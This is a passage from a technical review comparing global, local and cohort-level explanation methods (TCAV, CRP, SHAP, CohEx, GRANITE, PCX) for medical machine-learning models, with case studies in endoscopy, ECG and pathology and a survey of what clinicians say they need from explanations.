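Concept relevance propagation (CRP) gave a different result. It treats each channel of the network as a concept, so the researchers had to find a channel that represented instruments. They took the 9 to 12 channels with the largest average weights in the CAVs, examined their heatmaps on correctly classified images, and identified channel 1063 for normal images and channel 682 for abnormal ones. Channel 1063 had positive relevance in the two normal images they present, which suggests that the instrument contributed to the network's classification of the bowel as normal.

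To test this, they cut insertion tubes (the long, flexible part of an endoscope) out of some images and pasted them into images without instruments. With the tubes added, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, so the network missed about 160 more of every 1,000 abnormal images. Accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967.

Storås and colleagues are inconsistent about where the two methods disagree. They first contrast the CRP result with TCAV's insignificant result for the normal class, but later in the same discussion they write that the methods disagree only about instruments in the abnormal class. The relevance scores they describe fit the first statement.

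### Why scope does not explain the disagreement

TCAV and CRP may have given different results because TCAV averaged away an effect that CRP could detect in single images, because the methods represent the concept differently, or both. TCAV uses a direction across all 2,048 channels, while CRP uses one channel. The structure of the network makes it possible to separate these two possible causes.

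Only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the layer with the CAVs, so every patient has the same sensitivity to a given CAV, and that CAV's TCAV score must be 0 or 1. Averaging over patients therefore hides no differences between them. For the concept to be insignificant over 20 CAVs, some CAVs must have pointed in a direction that raises the class score and others in a direction that lowers it. This inconsistency came from the choice of example images.

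Under CRP's basic rule, the relevance of channel $j$ for class $k$ is $w_{jk}\,\bar a_j(x)$, where $w_{jk}$ is the channel's weight in the final layer and $\bar a_j(x)$ is its average activation in image $x$. The patient's image affects only the size of this relevance. Activations at this layer can't be negative, so the relevance has the same sign as $w_{jk}$ in every image where the channel is active. The finding that channel 1063 supports "normal" therefore applies to the whole network, and an analyst could have read it from the final layer's weights without looking at any patient's image.

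One possible reason the global and local explanations disagree is that the network responds differently to different instruments. Storås and colleagues found that it associated instruments marked "20" with the abnormal class. For bright white instruments, the most relevant channels didn't represent an instrument.

A made-up example shows how this could produce their results. Suppose channel 1 responds to insertion tubes and adds 2 points to the "normal" score per unit of activation, while channel 2 responds to another type of instrument and subtracts 2 points. If the example images contain both types equally often, the CAV is about (0.71, 0.71), and the sensitivity is 2 × 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = 0. With slightly more insertion tubes, the CAV might be (0.75, 0.66) and the sensitivity +0.18, so every image would count as positive. With slightly fewer, the CAV might be (0.66, 0.75) and the sensitivity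 −0.18, so every image would count as negative.

The TCAV score would jump between 0 and 1 from one example set to the next, and "instrument" would look insignificant. Yet pasting in a tube that activates channel 1 by one unit would add 2 points to any image's "normal" score. In this example, averaging over types of instrument hides the effect.

Noise from the small example sets could also flip the signs. Storås and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different logic of the two methods, and mention that linear classifiers can give a skewed estimate of a concept's direction.

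### What the pasting test establishes

The pasting test is good evidence that the network misuses insertion tubes, and the training data may explain why. When an endoscope bends back on itself to view the top of the stomach or the end of the rectum, its tube appears in the picture. The training data include both views as normal landmarks, so the network could have learned that a visible tube means "normal". The prototypes the researchers extracted for normal images also included the tube.

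The test measures this effect imperfectly. A pasted tube can cover the lesion that made an image abnormal, which would lower accuracy even if the tube itself had no effect on the prediction. Pasting a same-sized patch of normal bowel in the same place would control for this. Accuracy also changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, so it does not reflect smaller shifts in the score. Finally, the result applies to insertion tubes, whereas the TCAV concept was instruments in general.

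The change in accuracy is also a global result, since it describes a whole class of images. So the evidence against TCAV's global explanation came from another global measurement, and the local explanations were mainly useful for choosing what to test.

To isolate the effect of scope, the researchers would need to use the same concept representation, layer, images and measure for both global and local explanations. For example, they could paste the same tube into each image, record the change in its "normal" score, and report both the individual changes and their average. If the individual changes were large but cancelled out, averaging would explain why the global explanation missed the effect. If the average was also large, a good global explanation should have shown the effect. The accuracy figures suggest that the average is large.

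### One measurement at both scopes

A study of sleep recordings comes close to this design, although it explains measured signals rather than concepts. In *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify whether a person was awake or in one of four sleep stages. The network used 30-second samples of brain activity, eye movements and muscle activity from 22 people with insomnia.

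One study measured a signal's importance in a single sample by replacing the signal with simulated electrical noise and recording how much the probability of the predicted stage changed. It then averaged the absolute changes over many samples to get a global score. The local and global explanations therefore came from the same measurement and differed only in scope.

Globally, brain activity was the most important signal for recognising that a person was awake. But in the first 20 minutes of one recording from subject 12, eye movements mattered more than brain activity while the subject was awake. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method CRP is based on, showed the same reversal.

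Globally, muscle activity had little importance for any sleep stage. But it spiked between minutes 60 and 80 of the same recording, and the network misclassified the stage. The relevance scores showed that the spike had affected the classification. A technician who had seen only the global ranking would have had little reason to check the muscle signal.

The reversal shows that aggregation can hide the main evidence for a prediction, but one recording can't show how often this happens. Ellis and colleagues also compared the importance scores across participants and found more differences by sex than by medication or age. This evidence is weak because only seven participants were men and the analysis appears to treat almost 2,000 samples from each person as separate observations.

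### Average and individual gait in Parkinson's screening

Farfoura and colleagues report the average contribution of each gait concept in their Parkinson's network for people with and without the disease. A positive contribution is meant to indicate the disease. C1, which they interpret as a weak push-off from the ground, separates the groups best, with an average contribution of about +2.0 in people with Parkinson's and −1.0 in healthy people.

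These averages show that C1 is important to the network and suggest that it should count against Parkinson's in a healthy person. But in the healthy example that the researchers present, C1 contributed about +1.0, which is closer to the Parkinson's average than to the healthy one. C10, which they link to balance, contributed about +2.1, even though its average in healthy people was near zero or negative. C12, which they link to variable step length, contributed −0.4 and offset only a small part of these two increases.

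Global and local explanations can also rank the concepts differently. In the example from a person with Parkinson's, C10 contributed about 2.7 and C1 about 2.1, although the gap between the group averages is almost twice as large for C1.

When the network wrongly flags a healthy person, the explanation for that person is especially likely to differ from the average explanation for healthy people, which mostly describes why the network clears others. In the training run behind these figures, the network flagged 11 of 28 healthy test participants at a probability threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.81 reduced this to 6, but the network then missed 10 of 64 people with Parkinson's instead of 7.

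Individual explanations are also limited because each covers only a brief window of walking, which may not be typical of the person. The concept names are uncertain too. No concept has a correlation above 0.16 with the readings from any region of the foot, so "weak push-off" is a hypothesis about what C1 detects. Farfoura and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of C12. In one analysis, its activation is negative in people with Parkinson's and positive in healthy people, and in another the signs are reversed. A doctor could therefore see the correct contribution next to the wrong description of the patient's gait.

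### Concept contributions on pathology slides

A pathology slide can contain cancer and healthy tissue, so an explanation needs to identify which tissue and which concepts led to the prediction. In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) built a model that divides a slide into small patches and selects 20 of them. To detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, it scores each patch for 13 concepts, such as "enlarged nuclei". A model trained on images and text produces these scores by measuring how well a patch matches a written description.

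The contribution of concept $c$ to a slide's raw score is

$$\kappa_c=w_c\sum_{j=1}^{20}f_{jc}\,\beta_c$$

where $f_{jc}$ is the concept's value in patch $j$, $w_c$ is a fixed weight, and $\beta_c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates for this slide. These contributions and a constant add up exactly to the raw score.

For the global explanation, Sun and colleagues averaged the contributions over all tumour slides in the training set, and separately over all normal slides. A pathologist confirmed that the concepts with the largest averages for tumours, such as disorganised cells, are important signs of cancer. The pathologist also expected every tumour concept to count against cancer in normal slides, but the averages didn't fully match this.

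The averages seem to describe many slides reasonably well. A silhouette score measures, from −1 to 1, how much more similar cases are to their own class than to the other class. For the slides' concept contributions, the score was 0.52 on the lymph-node dataset and 0.58 on a prostate dataset.

But averaging across slides could still make the model appear to use more concepts than it does for any one slide. For each slide, the model sets $\beta_c$ close to zero for many of the concepts ranked in the lower three-quarters. With 13 concepts, this leaves only three or four with much influence. If one tumour slide depends mostly on enlarged nuclei and another on disorganised cells, the average will show moderate contributions from both, a pattern found in neither slide.

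Sun and colleagues also asked three pathologists to review 20 slides, including four that the model had misclassified. For each of those four, at least two pathologists were uncertain about the prediction and suggested further examination. The patches revealed mistakes that the class averages could not have. In one missed cancer, the pathologists saw tumour tissue among the 20 patches, and in one false alarm, the patches showed only normal connective tissue.

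The pathologists saw the prediction, the selected tissue patches and a list of possible concepts, but not how much each concept had contributed. Looking at the patches was enough to make them doubt the prediction, so their doubt doesn't show that the concept contributions helped.

The pathologists also chose the five most significant concepts for each slide. Their choices overlapped with the model's top five by 25% to 55% on average, depending on the pathologist and dataset, and with each other's by 48% to 65%. The contributions could still be correct where overlap is low, because the model may rely on different evidence from a pathologist. Incorrect concept values are a bigger concern. In a preliminary experiment, patches of fat cells scored highly for "fibrous tissue". After a pathologist checked example patches, the researchers removed concepts with this kind of mismatch.

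### Mortality risk and the features that remain

Global rankings can also determine what a local explanation can include. In *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2022) predicted deaths from US health survey data on 47,261 people. Their 151 features were measurements and questionnaire answers, not concepts. They calculated each feature's SHAP value for each person, in log-odds, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value.

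A global ranking of features shows which ones matter most overall, but not how they affect the prediction for a particular person. For example, in one model, both low and high uric acid levels raised the predicted risk of death within five years. Two people could therefore get the same contribution from uric acid for opposite reasons, and a doctor would need the measured level to tell which applied. The effect of blood lead also varied with age.

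Qiu and colleagues then used the ranking to build shorter risk scores. They trained a model, removed the five features with the lowest mean absolute SHAP values, retrained it, and repeated this until they had the number of features they wanted. Models with 20 features still predicted deaths well. For five-year mortality in adults, one ranked a person who died above one who survived 89% of the time.

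This procedure can remove features that rarely matter but strongly affect the predictions for some individuals. The mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees* had many medical test results that mattered greatly for only a few people. Suppose a result adds 4 to the log-odds for 1% of people and has no effect for the rest. Its mean absolute contribution is 0.04, so the procedure would remove it before a feature that raises or lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.05.

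Removing a test result that indicates high risk in only 1% of patients might barely change a model's overall accuracy. But unless other features carried the same information, the model would badly underestimate those patients' risk. Their individual explanations couldn't reveal the problem, because they would correctly describe a model that no longer used the test result. Finding the problem would require comparing these patients' predictions with those of the full model.

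### Heart recordings and a group with doubtful labels

*Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) combined global tests with averages of local explanations for two networks that diagnose heart conditions. The study used 21,799 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through several channels called leads.

For the global tests, the researchers turned cardiologists' rules into TCAV concepts. One rule for left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, is that the main spike of each heartbeat lasts more than 120 milliseconds. They trained each network ten times and calculated ten CAVs per concept for each trained copy. They accepted a result only if the classifier behind the CAV was more than 70% accurate and the TCAV scores were consistently above or consistently below 0.5. With both network designs,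 the rules for all three tested diseases raised the network's score for the matching disease in nearly every layer.

The researchers needed a local explanation method that highlights the right part of a heartbeat, so they tested four on networks trained to predict the height of one particular wave. Three of the methods often highlighted the main spike even when the network was predicting the height of a smaller wave before or after it. This isn't necessarily an error, because a network might use the main spike to locate the other waves. But if it is an error, averaging over patients would not remove it. The researchers chose saliency maps, which measure how strongly the output responds to each point in the signal.

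They aligned these maps by heartbeat and averaged them over the 100 recordings with the highest predicted probability of each condition. For heart attacks affecting the front wall, the average highlighted the leads and the part of the heartbeat that cardiologists examine. This is reassuring about typical cases, but the average excludes predictions the model was less confident about.

Wagner and colleagues found some of those doubtful cases when they grouped individual maps by similarity. They first tested this on heart attacks already known to be in either the front or the lower wall of the heart. The groups matched the known location in 90% of 1,952 recordings, compared with 75% when they grouped the raw signals. These are best-case figures because they used the known locations to choose the grouping method and its settings.

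They then examined heart attacks affecting the front wall and the septum (the wall between the heart's two sides), for which they had no known subgroups to look for. The maps again formed two groups. In one, a normal upward spike was missing from three leads, a sign of damage through the full thickness of the heart muscle. In the other, a small spike remained in some or all of these leads, which suggests milder damage.

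For patients with a remaining spike, the simpler of the two networks gave a normal ECG a higher average probability (0.41) than a front-wall heart attack (0.27). For all patients diagnosed with a front-wall heart attack, the averages were 0.09 and 0.72. Women made up 69% of the patients with a remaining spike, compared with 53% of all patients with the diagnosis.

A detailed review of ten women's recordings from this group found that modern standards would class them as normal variants, although the dataset had labelled them as heart attacks under older criteria. TCAV had also found that female sex raised the "normal" score in both network designs, but that result applies to women in general. It couldn't identify the women whose diagnosis was doubtful or show that the remaining spike distinguished them.

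## Explanations for groups of similar patients

The researchers found the doubtful heart-attack labels by grouping recordings with similar explanations. An average over all patients would have hidden that group, and one patient's explanation could not have shown that others shared the pattern. Cohort explanations fall between these two levels. Each covers a group of patients for whom the model behaves similarly, so the developer reads only a handful.

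### How splitting patients reduces the error

If one average stands in for every patient's contribution, the mean squared error equals the variance of the contributions. Suppose an analyst splits the $n$ patients into groups, and group $j$ has $n_j$ patients, a mean contribution of $m_j$ and a variance of $s_j^2$. The law of total variance divides the overall variance into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-m)^2=\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,s_j^2+\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,(m_j-m)^2$$

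The first part is the error that remains when each patient gets their group's average. The second is the error that the split removes. This second part can't be negative, so splitting never raises the mean squared error for the patients used to compute the averages, and it lowers that error only if the group averages differ.

Concept C contributed +2 in fifty patients and −2 in the other fifty, so its contributions have a variance of 4. If another finding determines the sign, splitting the patients on that finding reduces the variance within each group to 0. Splitting on an unrelated finding that leaves each group half positive and half negative keeps the variance at 4.

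A split that reduces the overall error can still make the explanation less accurate for some patients. Concept B contributed +4 in five patients and 0 in the other 95. If a split groups those five with five patients who lack the concept, the group's average is 2, the average for everyone else is 0, and the mean squared error falls from 0.76 to 0.40. But for the five patients without the concept, the error rises from 0.2 under the overall average to 2 under the group average.

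With groups of one, every $s_j^2$ is zero and each group average is the patient's own contribution, so the cohort explanation has turned back into a local one. The error is zero only in the sense that the explanation matches the calculated contribution, which may itself be wrong. Independent noise in the calculated contributions, with variance $\varepsilon^2$, affects a group average just as it affects the overall one. The expected squared error is

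$$s_j^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n_j}$$

Smaller groups tend to reduce the first term but increase the second. For concept C with a noise variance of 1, the error is 4.01 for the overall average, 1 for each patient's own explanation, and 0.02 for two correctly chosen groups of fifty.

### CohEx: regroup and recompute

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses invented patients to illustrate the problem of how to form the groups. Each patient has two features, age and the share of family members with a disease. The model is a small decision tree whose predicted risk rises with both. A feature counts as important for a patient if a small change in it would change the prediction.

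On average, age is more important than family history, but the pattern differs across three groups. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history. Only age matters for young or middle-aged patients with a weak one. Neither matters much for older patients, presumably because no small change would alter their predictions.

CohEx searches for such groups in a loop:

1. Pick some patients at random as centres, and assign every other patient to the centre with the most similar features.
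2. Recompute each patient's local explanation, using only the patients in the same group as reference data.
3. Average the explanations in each group.
4. Try adding and removing centres, and keep changes that make the explanations within groups more alike.
5. Return to step 2 until the grouping stops improving.

The method repeats the whole search from several random starts and keeps the best result. It also applies a penalty if the number of groups exceeds a threshold the analyst chooses. Setting the threshold to one, with a large penalty, produces a global explanation, and setting it to the number of patients produces the equivalent of local explanations.

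Step 2 is the main difference from simpler methods, which compute all the local explanations once and then average them by group. Those explanations depend on patients outside the group. SHAP, for example, compares a patient with the whole reference population. Suppose half the patients are over 60, and two models both give everyone over 60 a risk score of 1. For younger patients, the first model gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Age then contributes 0.5 to an older patient's score in the first model and 0.25 in the second, entirely because the models give younger patients different scores. If the reference data contain only patients over 60, age contributes 0 in both.

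Recomputing contributions with the group as the baseline also changes what they explain. A contribution of 0 for age is correct for explaining why one older patient scores higher than another, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know why the model flags older patients at all, because the reason is their age. With SHAP and a linear model, signed contributions now also average to zero within every group, so the explanation needs a different summary. A cohort explanation should therefore state whether its baseline is the group or the whole population.

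Meng and colleagues tested for leakage by making models behave randomly outside a group while leaving them unchanged inside it. On the invented patients, this changed the group explanations by 0.005 for CohEx and by 0.016 for a version that computed the local explanations only once. CohEx was also the only method to find a region where family history mattered more than age. In the precomputed explanations, age was more important for almost every patient, so no grouping of them could have revealed that region.

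### Splitting where interactions are strongest

CohEx defines a group by how close patients are to a central patient, and such a group can be hard to describe in words. Regional methods produce rules such as "over 60" or "biopsy site visible", so a doctor can tell which group a new patient belongs to.

GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues developed in their work on aggregation bias, builds these rules like a decision tree. For each patient, it first varies one feature, holds the others fixed and records the output as a curve. It subtracts each curve's mean, so that the curves differ between patients only if the feature interacts with another feature. Then it tries every cut-off on every candidate feature, measures how much the curves vary within the two resulting groups, and keeps the split that leaves the least variation. It can split each group again in the same way.

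In a simulated example, the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of $x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and falls by 3 otherwise. A neural network trained on 500 such cases had an almost flat average curve for $x_1$, as if $x_1$ had no effect. GADGET split the cases once, at about $x_3=0$, which removed nearly all the variation. In endoscopy, the same procedure could show that redness raises an inflammation score except where there is a fresh biopsy site, if the biopsy site is a candidate feature. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will remove all the variation due to interactions if every interacting feature is a candidate.

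These methods don't split patients merely because they have different amounts of a concept. If concept B doesn't interact with other concepts and adds 4 to the score of anyone who has it, GADGET leaves all 100 patients in one group. That is reasonable because its explanation is a curve rather than a single number, so the doctor can look up the patient's value for B and read off 4 or 0.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, extend the approach to a different problem, which is that explanation methods often disagree about the same model. They trace the disagreement to interactions and to dependence between features. One of their examples is the model

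$$f=3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$$

where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and $x_4$ tends to be higher when $x_3$ is. Take a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$. A method that averages over the other features gives $x_1$ an effect of 0, because positive and negative effects cancel. A method that keeps the case's other features fixed gives 3. SHAP shares the interaction equally between the two features and gives 1.5. All three are correct by their own definitions, but among cases with $x_2=1$ they all give 3.

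Dependence between $x_3$ and $x_4$ causes a similar disagreement over how much credit $x_4$ should get. Some methods credit it only with its own term, $2x_4$, while others add the information it gives about $x_3$. In a medical model, redness might get extra credit because red tissue often bleeds. Splitting on $x_3$ removes the disagreement, because $x_4$ then gives no further information about $x_3$.

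GRANITE searches for the splits of the data that make two chosen explanation methods agree most closely. In models of bicycle rentals, a single split reduced the gap between individual and average effects to 26% to 30% of its original size. Three levels of splitting, which produce at most eight groups, reduced it to 3% to 4%. Three levels also reduced the gap due to dependence between features to 11% to 16% of its original size. These figures are for test data that was not used to choose the splits.

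Bicycle demand suits this approach because it changes abruptly between working days and days off. If the effect of inflammation changed gradually with age, GRANITE might need many age bands to describe it. Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on tabular data and mention concepts in image models only as a possible extension. Agreement between methods also doesn't show that the concept values are correct.

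### Prototypes of how a model reaches a prediction

Grouping ordinary heatmaps doesn't work well for image models. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) points out that it sorts images mainly by where the important pixels are, so the same watermark in two corners would produce two groups. Their method averages the heatmap within named segments of each image, such as "eyes", and compares the segments across images.

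Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) groups images by the relevance of their concepts instead. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use the channel scores from concept relevance propagation, so that each image becomes a list of relevance scores, $\nu$. For each class $k$, PCX describes the lists of all the training images as a mixture of clusters:

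$$p^k(\nu)=\sum_i\lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i^k,\Sigma_i^k)$$

Here $\lambda_i^k$ is the share of images in cluster $i$, $\mu_i^k$ is the cluster's centre, and $\Sigma_i^k$ describes its spread. Each centre is a prototype, a typical combination of concepts that leads the model to this class. PCX illustrates each prototype with the real image closest to it.

For a new image, PCX finds the most likely cluster and subtracts the prototype's scores from the image's own:

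$$\Delta=\nu-\mu_i^k$$

A positive difference means the model relied on a concept more than usual, and a negative one means it relied on the concept less. In one photograph of a flamingo, the water contributed more than usual and the red colour less. An image that is unlikely under every cluster of its predicted class is an outlier, and the software can flag it for review.

Dreyer and colleagues found that prototypes sorted images of eight related animals into classes more accurately with relevance scores than with activations. With relevance scores from their preferred method, 56% to 71% of the assignments were correct, depending on the network, compared with 25% to 42% with activations.

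Storås and colleagues applied PCX to their endoscopy model, with four prototypes for normal images and four for abnormal ones. Among the abnormal images, polyps that doctors had dyed blue formed a cluster well away from other polyps, and another group had concepts characteristic of inflammation. Some prototypes for normal images depended on the insertion tube and others on a small green inset showing the endoscope's position, although neither is evidence of a healthy bowel.

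The single TCAV score for instruments was not significant and had not revealed the tube. The prototypes did not require a list of concepts in advance, so they could also reveal the green display, which the researchers had not thought to test. But a cluster can't prove that the display changes predictions. Proving that would require an experiment like the one in which the researchers pasted tubes into other images.

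The blue cluster raises a practical concern about the dye that doctors spray during an examination to see a polyp's surface better. One of the gastroenterologists who reviewed the explanations noted that software often mistakes a polyp for a new one when its appearance changes, and Storås and colleagues think their network may have the same weakness. An average for "polyp" would combine the dyed and undyed appearances, and a local explanation of either kind of image would look unremarkable by itself.

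People still have to name the prototypes. The five gastroenterologists largely agreed on what the prototypes represented and recognised most of them as particular findings, conditions or parts of the anatomy. Two prototypes both represented colon polyps, so separate clusters need not correspond to separate diagnoses.

### One concept vector per image

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) tests TCAV's assumption that a concept has the same direction in every image by fitting a separate vector for each image. The method needs an outline of the concept, such as a car, in the image. It then fits a weight for each channel so that the weighted sum of the channels' activation maps is high inside the outline and low outside it. These weights are the local concept embedding.

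In networks trained to detect objects, the vectors for "car" from different images formed three clusters, for near, mid-distance and distant cars. If the concept had a single direction, they would have formed one tight cluster. Vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped, partly because of labelling errors and partly because "truck" included everything from vans to articulated lorries. Finding these clusters requires a separate vector for each image. Mikriukov and colleagues report that training one vector on as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller clusters.

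Redrawing the outlines with the vectors showed how much accuracy was lost by averaging. Each image's own vector was the most accurate. The average vector of a cluster did about as well as a standard vector trained on all the images, and the average over the whole concept did worse.

Clustering vectors from individual images could help with a concept such as "instrument", because different types of instrument may push an endoscopy model's predictions in opposite directions. An analyst who found separate clusters for tubes and forceps could build a CAV for each. But Mikriukov and colleagues did not test the method on medical images, and drawing outlines takes doctors' time. The vectors also describe how a network encodes a concept but don't measure how much it contributed to a prediction. And because each vector separates a concept from its surroundings in one image, identical polyps could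 get different vectors if one is on healthy tissue and the other on inflamed tissue.

### Objections to group explanations

All these methods leave the number of groups at least partly to the analyst, and the choice affects what the analyst finds. In a network's "carton" class, Dreyer and colleagues found a set of outlier images of cats sitting in cartons, where the network was using the cats as evidence. When they used more prototypes, these images got their own prototype. Statistical criteria can help with the choice. Mikriukov and colleagues use one to choose the number of clusters in their maps, and GRANITE undoes splits that achieve too little. Someone still has to set that threshold, so it is sensible to report how the error changes as the number of groups grows.

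Using more groups also leaves fewer patients in each. Dreyer and colleagues found that prototypes became less stable as their number increased, and they warn that estimates of a cluster's spread are unreliable with little data. The endoscopy layer has 2,048 channels, so fully describing one cluster's spread would take about 2.1 million numbers, but the main test set had 366 abnormal images.

Even with plenty of data, the groups may not be reproducible. Meng and colleagues ran CohEx repeatedly on the same data and compared the groupings on a scale where 100% means identical and 0% means no better than chance. Agreement was 41% for the invented patients and 44% for bicycle rentals. *REPID*, the rule-based forerunner of GADGET, scored 47% for the patients and 100% for the rentals. A patient's group explanation could therefore change if someone reran CohEx on the same data.

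CohEx does better once the groups are fixed. Adding a random patient to a group changed its explanations less than it changed those of any competing method. A hospital could therefore define the groups in advance, for example by diagnosis, and use the variance within each group to check whether the model treats those patients alike.

Some patients won't fit any group, but CohEx and the rule-based methods assign them to one anyway. PCX can flag them, and with a network trained on birds it was very good at recognising images from unrelated datasets. It was less reliable when the outliers were animals from the same family as the class, ranking an outlier as more unusual than a genuine member 71% to 83% of the time. Detecting an unfamiliar disease that resembles a common one is probably closer to this second test.

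A prediction can fit a group well and still be unsound. PCX classed a blurry, unrelated image as a typical "Windsor tie" because the network had learned from low-resolution training photographs to associate blur with ties. In the endoscopy model, a normal image with a visible insertion tube would likewise count as typical.

Finally, a group explanation can still be wrong about an individual patient. Five of the ten patients in the group for concept B did not have the concept, and the group average was wrong about all ten. PCX handles this problem best because it reports the patient's own relevance scores along with their difference from the prototype. A doctor could see that a patient resembles the inflammation group but that the instrument contributed more than usual. However, this comparison depends on the accuracy of the local scores. A channel that mixes two concepts will mix them in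 the prototype too, so the difference may look reassuringly small.

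## What clinicians say they need from each kind of explanation

When researchers ask clinicians which explanations they want, the answers depend a good deal on the situation the clinicians have in mind. A doctor may have a say in whether her hospital adopts a model. She also has to learn how it behaves, decide what to do when it flags a patient, and sometimes work out why it was wrong.

Most of the research is about risk scores calculated from measurements and notes, so it is only indirectly relevant to concept explanations. The main exception is the endoscopy study, in which five gastroenterologists judged concept explanations of a working model.

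### Deciding whether to adopt a tool

For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know far more than the reasoning behind single predictions, including the network's known strengths and limitations and what its developers had designed it to optimise. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion, such as those colleagues' standards and how well these fit with their own.

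This is global information, but a ranking of concepts wouldn't include most of it. For example, a pathologist can't learn from a TCAV score for "irregular glands" whether the developers wanted to minimize missed cancers or false alarms.

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The clinicians wanted to know what a model takes into account and where it falls short. They didn't expect perfect predictions and would accept an inaccurate model if they understood why it underperformed, for example because it lacked access to part of a patient's history. They expected to see how important each variable is both across the population and for the individual patient.

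Both studies are early accounts of what clinicians expected. The Toronto clinicians responded to imagined alarms, and most already knew a fair amount about machine learning. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 clinicians who had a real warning system on their wards. One physician wanted to know which patients the developers had trained it on, and would not have relied on it for patients outside intensive care if it had been trained only on patients there. Another wanted a published study of the system's benefits and evidence that it treats all populations fairly. Both wanted evidence about the model that no explanation of its predictions would provide.

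Some clinicians don't need local explanations if they know how a model works in general. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), quotes a doctor who could accept not seeing the parameters behind each prediction, as long as doctors knew which parameters the model included.

### Learning how the tool behaves

Schwartz and colleagues studied CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), a warning system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. It relies on nurses documenting care differently when a patient worries them. Each patient gets a green, yellow or red circle. Clicking the circle opens a dashboard that shows how much each of five categories of information influenced that patient's prediction: the content of nursing notes, the frequency of nursing notes, the frequency of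 vital sign recordings, the frequency of comments on vital signs, and the medication given.

The interviews covered eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two US hospitals. The clinicians wanted global explanations as well as local ones. One physician asked which words and phrases the system looks for, how many notes it looks back over, and what "vital sign frequency" means.

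Vital sign frequency is how often nurses record measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, not the readings themselves. A doctor who sees it at the top of a patient's explanation on the dashboard might search the chart for an abnormal reading, when the model had responded to the extra checks. The local explanation would be correct, but she would misread it because she didn't know how the model works in general.

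Global knowledge also lets staff challenge a model. One nurse doubted that the frequency of nursing notes could predict anything, because this nurse writes one note at the end of every shift even if nothing has happened. The developers could check whether that habit is common on the ward.

It can also change how staff behave. Some nurses said they had changed, or would change, their documentation to make the score match their own impression of the patient. But CONCERN was trained on notes written without a score in mind. If nurses start adding comments to raise the score, a comment no longer means what it meant in the training data.

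Many of the interviewees had only a limited understanding of CONCERN. Schwartz and colleagues think one reason may be that the hospitals introduced it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little opportunity for in-person training. Such training can affect how people use a tool. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021), Cai's group reports that introductory materials influenced pathologists' strategies for using an AI assistant.

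Clinicians' needs may change with experience. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which six paediatricians rated different kinds of explanation for a diagnostic system. The paediatricians expected the system's certainty and the evidence for and against a diagnosis to stay important. They expected a list of the information used and the diagnoses of similar patients to become less useful over time.

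### Acting on one patient's result

When a model flags a patient, clinicians want to know what about that patient triggered the flag. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they hadn't suspected. The clinicians wanted to see the variables behind the alarm, so that they could compare them with their own judgement, and to know what had changed in the patient's condition.

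The clinicians needed explanations that were short and that they could act on. Tonekaboni and colleagues give age as an example of an important variable that isn't worth showing if the next steps are the same at every age. The clinicians found it somewhat useful to see similar past patients when making a diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where time is short.

The CONCERN users wanted similar things. A physician wanted to see whatever was "making the score change", and a nurse wanted to know which piece of information had led the algorithm to classify the patient as unstable. Many wanted to know which single feature or value had turned a patient yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues point out that many predictive models don't allow such a simple answer.

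For example, suppose a warning score is the sum of three contributions, measured against an average patient, and the circle turns red when the score is above 1.5.

| Feature | Contribution yesterday | Contribution today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of nursing notes | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Frequency of vital signs | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Medication | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Total | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

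A single "reason" for the red circle would leave out most of the explanation. The content of the notes contributes most to today's score, but the frequency of vital signs accounts for the whole change since yesterday. Removing any one of today's contributions would bring the total below 1.5, so the red circle required all of them.

To explain what changed since yesterday, a dashboard has to use the patient's own data from yesterday as its baseline. If it ranks contributions against an average patient instead, the notes come first and the doctor doesn't learn what changed.

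Clinicians may also mistake a contribution for a cause. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), a paper on decision support systems, warns that explanations are based on correlations, which clinicians could wrongly assume are causal. In the example, checking the patient's vital signs less often would lower the score without making her safer.

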